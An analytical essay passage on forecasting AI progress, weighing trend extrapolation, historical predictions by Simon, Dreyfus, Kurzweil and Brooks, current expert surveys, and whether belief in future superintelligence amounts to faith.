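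80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* gives a reason to think that the gains from letting models think longer may have been a one-off. Companies could afford to let models think for a minute instead of answering at once, but there aren't enough chips in the world for models to think for 10 or 100 minutes about every ordinary question. METR's tasks can't show whether progress in reasoning slowed when this argument predicts, because the hardest tasks are at about the level models had reached by then.

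### Alexander on where progress will level off

In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander accepted that AI progress will level off but said nobody had a compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular point. His May 2026 essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, lists people who predicted a leveling-off too early, giving first place to Ge and colleagues. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would flatten out, and energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off year after year. Alexander also includes the airspeed record, which did level off. It has stood at about 3,500 km/h since engineers reached the limits of the last technology anyone was willing to fund. Alexander picked these examples, so they show that people can predict a leveling-off too early but not how often they do.

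For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a thing will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of

T / (T + x)

of lasting at least x years more. Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019. With T at 7, the trend has a 78% chance of lasting two more years, a 50% chance of lasting seven and a 26% chance of lasting twenty.

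However, he also says to start counting when the trend last changed shape. Epoch dates such a change to April 2024, about two years before his essay. With T at 2, the trend has a 50% chance of lasting another two years and a 22% chance of lasting another seven. The rule's results therefore depend heavily on the starting date. The next change could also be another acceleration rather than a stall.

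Alexander's main argument is a good answer to the claim that progress will stop at today's level. It also counts against the idea that machines must stop just short of human ability, since chess programs passed the world champion without stalling near his level. Anyone who predicts a limit should be able to explain what would stop progress there.

But not knowing where the ceiling is doesn't mean it is above human level. Suppose AI scores 60 on some front, the best humans score 80, and the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 160. AI then has a 20% chance of never catching up, even though nobody has given a compelling argument that the ceiling is at any particular point. If AI scored 20 on another front where the best humans also score 80, and the ceiling were equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 120, the chance would be 60%. A wider gap leaves more places for progress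 to stop, and to outthink humans on all fronts, AI would have to close even the widest one.

Alexander says that people who claim the trend will *never* reach some level have to explain why. That is fair, but by the same rule anyone who claims that AI will pass every human ability has to explain why AI's ceiling isn't below the human level in any of them.

### Simon, Dreyfus and other forecasters

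In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this took nearly forty.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined past predictions more systematically and found that experts' dates for human-level AI were scattered, didn't converge over time, and looked no different from non-experts' dates. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

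Their case studies included the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name. The organisers expected a carefully chosen group to make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues call this forecast wildly inaccurate but add that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate at the time, because it came from the people who knew most about computers. Ray Kurzweil's predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* did better. Volunteers who checked them found them surprisingly good, though not nearly as good as he thought they were.

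The best early forecaster in the study by Armstrong and colleagues was a sceptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He argued in the 1960s that programs following explicit rules would soon run into trouble, because people rely on intuition and context that nobody can write down as rules. He compared the field's early successes to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. Armstrong and colleagues consider his work very prescient and think it could have helped AI researchers if he hadn't antagonised them so much. But he was right about the rule-based programs of his time, and today's neural networks don't work that way.

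Later sceptics made worse predictions about language models. In 2022 Gary Marcus was collecting GPT-3's blunders, such as failing to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making these mistakes. In his exchange with Aaronson, Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he agreed with Marcus that no amount of training text could fully make up for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots still couldn't tell that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

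Pinker admitted in 2022 that his intuitions about what large networks could do had already proved wrong, and in 2026 that he had underestimated language models. But he had also said that avoiding the blunders wouldn't show that GPT was close to general intelligence, and a correct count of trophies doesn't refute that. The two camps may also have been closer than they sounded. Aaronson noticed that Marcus and Alexander gave only modestly different probabilities for what AI would do by 2030.

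Simon forecast twenty years ahead with no series of measurements to extend, whereas Alexander forecast one or two AI models ahead along a trend he could see. Armstrong and colleagues found that forecasts based on models of a process did better than those based on expert judgement. Simon's failure is therefore a good reason to distrust a pioneer's hunch but a weaker reason to distrust METR's graph, though it does count against using that graph to predict 2046.

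### What forecasters expect now

Forecasters who give a date for AGI are often predicting different events. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from the public. AI Impacts ran Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey.

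| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
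| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, does well on a maths exam and a language test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system passes a harder Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on academic questions and programming problems | October 2032 |

The Metaculus dates are much earlier partly because the tasks are much easier. A system could assemble a model car and still manage a hospital poorly. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so their 2050 date corresponds to only about a 40% chance of such agreement by then. Their definition is also weaker than the claim that AI will outthink humans on all fronts, since a system could match a 90th-percentile lawyer and still be worse than the best one.

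There is good evidence that experts have been too cautious in forecasting AI's progress on benchmarks. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave AI a 9% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2%. AI reached that level in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concluded from recent results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also moved their 50% date for machines doing every task from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

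Other dates have moved later. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This is a system that can do the best programmer's part in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. By November, Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead read METR's data as showing a doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which is a reason to move dates earlier again.

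These movements aren't necessarily a fault, since forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives. But a date that moves by three years in a few months was never precise, and a report that quotes only its midpoint misleads readers.

### The law of acceleration

In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production was doubling at regular intervals and proposed a general law of acceleration. He applied it to thought as well and calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) tells this story to show that people were predicting something like the singularity long before computers.

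Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, and only secondarily about the machines. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and divide them into two groups. The strong group thinks the change is inevitable. In 1983, for example, Vinge was more certain that the singularity would come than about how it would come. The weak group thinks the change is probable. Bostrom, for example, makes it conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Fisher and Severini think the strong position needs a great deal of argument to support it.

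Kurzweil tried to meet that burden. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks a new one takes over as the old one flattens, so overall progress stays exponential. He extends the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the 2040s. Ge and colleagues' model has the same structure on a smaller scale, with reasoning taking over from basic ability. The weak point is that somebody has to invent each new technology in time, which nobody did for the airspeed record.

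Armstrong and colleagues test a trend by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does well on this test because it's hard to think of a small change that would have broken it while industrial civilisation survived. The recent trend in AI does less well. If nobody had developed reasoning models in 2024, Epoch's index might have kept rising by about 6 points a year instead of 14, although companies would presumably have put more effort into other methods.

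Fisher and Severini's history is a strong objection to the word "inevitable" but a weaker one to a modest forecast. Adams inferred the growth of thought from the growth of coal mining, while Epoch and METR at least measure what AI systems do, and someone who expects their trends to continue until 2028 does not have to assume a law of history. Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in transformative AI makes companies and governments compete to build it first. If so, as long as investors believe forecasts of rapid progress, those forecasts attract some of the money that keeps progress rapid.

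### Whether present methods will stall

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the curve for language models will flatten below the human level. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), the magazine Alliancy reports that he calls them "not a viable path" to that level. One of his arguments is that they produce text one fragment at a time and any fragment may take the answer off course, so small error rates add up over a long answer, as they did over the 50-step job.

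LeCun's argument assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. But reasoning models often notice their errors and go back, and Alpöge and Claude used software that rejected every invalid step in their proof. The argument is stronger where nothing checks the work. LeCun also says that language leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching and handling things, and METR's two-minute horizon for making coffee is consistent with this. But METR measured that horizon with a 2025 model, and many companies now train AI on video and robot data as well as text.

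*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes an economic case for doubting that language models were close to replacing people. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AI could do their jobs, the essay argues, firms would pay trillions for it, yet AI companies' revenue was about ten thousand times too small. The essay therefore defends sceptics who revise their criteria for general intelligence as AI improves. If AI passes a test once thought to require general intelligence but still can't do most jobs, it is reasonable to conclude that the test left something out.

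That gap has narrowed quickly. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's revenue run rate was a few hundred times smaller than the wages of all knowledge workers. Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability, since firms take years to reorganise around a new technology and competition can keep prices far below the wages AI replaces. Epoch's test of AI on its own staff's work is more direct evidence that AI still lacked something in November.

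AI as a whole may keep improving even if language models stall. LeCun left Meta to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and he expects machines to match people eventually. Progress might then pause and start again with a different method, as Kurzweil would predict. No one can estimate the length of such a pause from METR's past doublings, because they measure how fast one family of methods improved, not how long it takes to invent the next.

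## Whether belief in future superintelligence is a matter of faith

Nobody can say when a new method will arrive if the present ones stall, yet some people are sure that superintelligence is coming. Critics call this faith, and they can mean any of three things by it:

1. The belief has no evidence behind it.
2. The people who hold it ignore evidence.
3. What they believe looks like religion, with a coming end, a salvation and an all-powerful being.

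Suppose a man tells his village that its volcano will erupt this year. If nobody has felt a tremor and the volcano has been quiet for 5,000 years, the villagers have good reason to think he is wrong. If he would say the same whatever the instruments recorded, his word gives them no reason to expect an eruption, but the volcano may still erupt. If he adds that a god in the crater will spare the righteous, they learn something about him but almost nothing about whether the volcano will erupt. Of these three problems, only the lack of evidence counts directly against the prediction.

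### What the resemblance to religion explains

Belief in future superintelligence does resemble religious faith. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a dream in which technology mends a broken world, prolongs the life of the body and eventually frees the mind from matter. Geraci and Robinson trace the claims of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative".

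Kurzweil often sounds religious, which helps critics who call belief in superintelligence a matter of faith. Fisher and Severini report that he calls the singularity our "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread out from Earth and saturate the universe. In a documentary about his life, he answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists. Fisher and Severini also mention Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about an all-powerful, otherwise kindly AI that might punish people who hadn't helped create it. Beth Singler studies communities that deride religion and want to perfect human reason, and finds that they still return to religious stories.

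None of this makes the prediction false. Religions have long told of blind people who regained their sight, and surgeons now restore sight by removing cataracts. The all-fronts claim is also much narrower than Kurzweil's vision. It involves no afterlife or end of the world, and it could be true even if mind uploading is nonsense.

The belief's resemblance to religious faith matters to anyone who takes its popularity as evidence that it is true. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci argues that belief in transcendent machines results from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture, and notes that other approaches are common in Japan. If he is right, many people would hold the belief whether or not machines were improving, so its popularity is poor evidence for it.

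Fisher and Severini extend this suspicion to experts. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied instead on surveys of researchers, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who expect superintelligence are probably more likely to attend such conferences and to answer such questions. This is a fair objection to the surveys, but it has no bearing on whether a model can solve a new mathematical problem.

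### Newton's iPhone

Brooks (2017) makes a better argument in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, because it concerns how believers reason rather than what their beliefs resemble. In the MIT Technology Review version, he imagines handing Isaac Newton an iPhone in the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge. Newton watches it play a film and display his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. He can't explain any of this, so he can't tell what else the phone might do. He might wonder whether it turns lead into gold, and he wouldn't know that it needs charging.

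When Brooks doubts that anyone should fear AGI, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He replies that this isn't an argument. If nobody knows a machine's limits, people can credit it with any power they like and nobody can refute them. He calls this "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument".

He is right about anyone who meets every objection by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it. But some forecasters don't argue like that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that slow experiments would hold back some fields, and Chalmers says what could make his argument fail. The all-fronts claim also sets a standard that Newton would have understood, since the machine only has to beat people. He could have tested a claim that the phone multiplied faster than any clerk in Cambridge by comparing it with a clerk.

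The phone in the story is real, so something can look like magic to us and still be possible to build. Brooks doesn't deny this. He mostly disputes the claim that AGI will come soon. He says he would like AGI to exist, and that people are probably underestimating AI's long-term prospects while overestimating its short-term ones.

### The charge of fideism

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, turn the charge into a formal argument, which they published in full with Paul Bello in 2012. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word "fideism" to a nineteenth-century dispute within Catholic theology and says that philosophers still contest its use. Bringsjord and Bringsjord use it for the view that one ought to believe certain things without evidence, or even against it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

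1. The claim that the singularity will come within, say, a century is weighty, and it concerns something nobody has seen.
2. People can base such a belief on proofs or arguments (rationalism), on perceiving the thing itself (empiricism), or on neither (fideism).
3. The arguments for the singularity fail.
4. Nobody has perceived the singularity, and what people do perceive counts against it.
5. Believers in the singularity are therefore fideists.
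6. Fideism may be acceptable in religion but not in science and engineering, so nobody should take the belief seriously there.

Their model of a weighty and unseen belief comes from the Letter to the Hebrews, which describes faith as being sure of what we hope for and certain of what we do not see. Many people who expect superintelligence dread it, and many are far from certain. Someone who gives it a 30% chance this century, for example, doesn't fit the description. The definition also covers only claims that something will exist or happen, so a sceptic who is certain without any evidence that superintelligence will never come can't be a fideist.

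The choice between proof, perception and faith leaves out most of what people reasonably believe about the future. A doctor who tells a heavy smoker that he will probably have bad lungs at sixty is relying on statistics, not proof or perception. Bringsjord and Bringsjord do allow milder forms of rationalism, in which an "evident" argument will do instead of a proof, but then whether a belief is justified depends on how good the argument is. The argument with five premises is not a proof, but someone who has good reasons for each premise can, without relying on faith, think the conclusion likely but not certain.

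Their example of what people perceive was that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to hold a conversation. That was a good observation in 2011, but it is no longer true. If machines' failure to converse was evidence against the singularity then, the rule about evidence that applied to the bear tracks means that machines' success must be some evidence for it now, though it is weak evidence about fronts that don't depend on language.

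Even if all the arguments for the singularity failed, believers wouldn't be fideists. A fideist thinks that people ought to believe without evidence, whereas most believers in superintelligence think they have evidence. If they are wrong, they have reasoned badly, as Kempe did in his flawed proof of the four-colour theorem, but they haven't relied on faith. This doesn't settle whether machines will become superintelligent.

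Brooks's examples from 2017 are also out of date. He wrote that a program able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering how far a person can throw a Frisbee, or whether a three-month-old can play. Chatbots that accept photographs now answer such questions easily. He also called the success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, "an isolated event". He allowed that there might be more such events, so the success of language models didn't prove him wrong. But anyone who says today that there is *no* evidence for superintelligence has to explain why the progress since then doesn't count. It is much easier to argue that the evidence falls short of what the most confident believers claim.

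### Earlier apocalypses

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, Ben Landau-Taylor compares fear of AI with a century of similar fears. After the First World War, nearly every Western commentator worried that new weapons would destroy civilisation. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that aircraft would be the biggest cause. Later generations feared radioactive cobalt bombs, mass starvation, the exhaustion of metals and nuclear winter.

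Landau-Taylor finds much the same pattern each time. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, with looser assumptions and careful caveats. Activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He thinks the unjustified step, for AI as for the others, is from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

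That step is a weakness in much writing about superintelligence, and a reader who knows this history should be slower to accept the next vivid scenario. But the history is weaker evidence than it looks. People can only draw up such a list if civilisation has survived, so the list could never have included a scenario that came true. Some of the dangers also shrank because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor himself says that wealthy countries made industry filter its waste in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

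People who made predictions about weapons were also much better at foreseeing what the technology would do than whether society would survive it. Baldwin was wrong that bombers would end civilisation, but they did destroy cities. The atomic bomb proved right those who expected ever more powerful weapons after 1918. The all-fronts claim is about what the technology will do, so this record counts more heavily against Hubinger's figure for human extinction than against the expectation that machines will outthink people. Landau-Taylor agrees that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits.

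### Three tests of faith

To find out whether somebody holds a belief on faith, it is more useful to look at how they treat evidence than at what the belief resembles. Three questions work equally well for believers and sceptics:

- Do they say what would change their mind?
- Does their confidence change when their forecasts fail?
- Do they accept evidence that counts against them?

A forecast date for superintelligence can reasonably keep moving. Someone who thinks it has a 10% chance of arriving each year will always expect it to take another six or seven years, so her date will slip by a year every year. But she can't know that the chance is 10%. Suppose she starts out evenly divided between 10% a year and 1% a year. After ten years without superintelligence, her confidence in the 10% figure should fall from 50% to 28%, and her median date should go from about 17 years away to about 38.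 Her date should therefore slip by more than a year every year, and something is wrong with a forecast that has stayed twenty years away for decades.

Sceptics have also made forecasts that failed. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. Modis had been honest that his forecast was only notional, but if a forecaster always adds that caveat, no result can count against his forecasts.

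### A believer and a sceptic

Daniel Kokotajlo's belief is a good one to test because he publishes dates. After critics took the title of his group's scenario, *AI 2027*, as a prediction of AGI in that year, the group added a note, which Palladium quotes, explaining that 2027 was the most likely single year, while the authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2032. These claims are consistent, since someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less considers it the likeliest year but is still 80% sure that AGI won't arrive then. But a title with only that year in it was bound to mislead people.

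Landau-Taylor suspects that caveats of this kind save careful forecasters from ever being publicly wrong. They won't protect these forecasts for long, because all of those medians will have passed by the end of 2032. Kokotajlo has also changed his mind in public, moving his own estimate to around 2030, and he counts each day without a predicted event as slight evidence against it. He does well on all three questions, but moving a date is easier than giving up the expectation, and nobody will know whether he would give it up until his dates have kept failing for much longer.

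Yudkowsky's belief in superintelligence is harder to test because, according to Palladium, he makes a point of giving no dates for it. The passage of time therefore can't show that he was wrong about when it would come. Yet he told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that Bayes's theorem is a kind of second law of thermodynamics for cognition, and he spoke of well-calibrated beliefs, meaning that the things a person considers 99% likely happen about 99% of the time.

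Brooks is the best-documented sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space flight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) still shows the original wording. He says what would prove him wrong, such as a robot that before 2048 seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, or one that before 2050 understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old understands people.

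He also admits mistakes. He had no idea in 2018 that language models were coming. He expected that by 2025 there would be products that could hold a conversation and remember long-term what people had told them, and he now says he was too optimistic. In most of the errors he admits, the world moved even more slowly than he had predicted.

His record of accepting contrary evidence is mixed. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as a success. But he explains in the same scorecard that language models are built on deep neural networks, so a stricter marker might not count them as "beyond deep learning."

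He has also added a category called "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened sooner than he predicted but that, in his view, aren't what companies had promised. Waymo's taxis, for example, seem to drive themselves, but remote staff can give them instructions, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers leave open. The distinction is real, but a category like this lets a forecaster decide afterwards not to count an apparent failure.

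Brooks doesn't always use that freedom in his own favour. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he loosened his definition of a driverless taxi to include Waymo's. That made it easier to refute his prediction that fifty big American cities wouldn't have such taxis before 2028. He then marked the prediction correct 18 months early, because Waymo was aiming for only ten cities in 2026. He is probably right, though he could have waited for the deadline.

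### The AI effect

Some sceptics say that a task requires intelligence until a machine can do it, and then deny that it ever did. AI researchers call this the AI effect. Brooks came close to doing this in 2017, when he wrote that the programs that beat the champions at chess and Go had no idea what a game was, or even that they were playing one. A sceptic could say that about any program forever, since nobody can observe whether a program has an idea.

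But Brooks also wrote that those programs were much less able than human players to adapt to a small change in the rules, a claim that people can check. This is a fair way to revise a test, because he named the missing ability before a machine had it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could do well at games whose rules it had to discover. A sceptic who had relied on adaptability should count this against his view, even if he then names another missing ability.

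Believers can make the opposite mistake and lower the standard until their prediction counts as true. Marcus complained that executives had announced the singularity without defining it. Without a definition, a believer whose predicted date has passed can always say that the singularity happened and most people failed to notice.

### Who profits

Each side accuses the other of having a motive. Fisher and Severini report that Andreessen, who invests in AI, has called some pessimists "self-interested opportunists" because chief executives of established companies would gain from rules that kept start-ups out. AI companies attract investors by promising enormous progress, and charities that warn of disaster depend on donors who are worried about it. Hinton has attributed part of the disagreement to temperament, and said his own fears came from being "mildly depressed".

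Sceptics have interests too. Brooks co-founded Robust AI, which sells mobile robots to warehouses and factories, and he argues that investors are wasting money on humanoid ones. The company's website includes his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*. He is open about his businesses, and he knows robots well from building and selling them. He has also spent eight years publicly predicting that things will take longer than others expect, and being wrong would embarrass him.

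A person's interest in a claim makes their word weaker evidence for it, but doesn't weaken evidence that other people can check. If a chief executive would call his product revolutionary whether or not it was, his saying so has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its motives stopped mattering once two outside groups had verified the code. Its engineers also reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's interest in a high figure still matters because nobody outside had checked that report.

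The same goes for Brooks's claim that Waymo's cars still depend on people. He has a commercial reason to say so, but Waymo's own account supports him. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left its taxis blocking junctions. Waymo explained that the cars had been sending requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights and that the requests had piled up.
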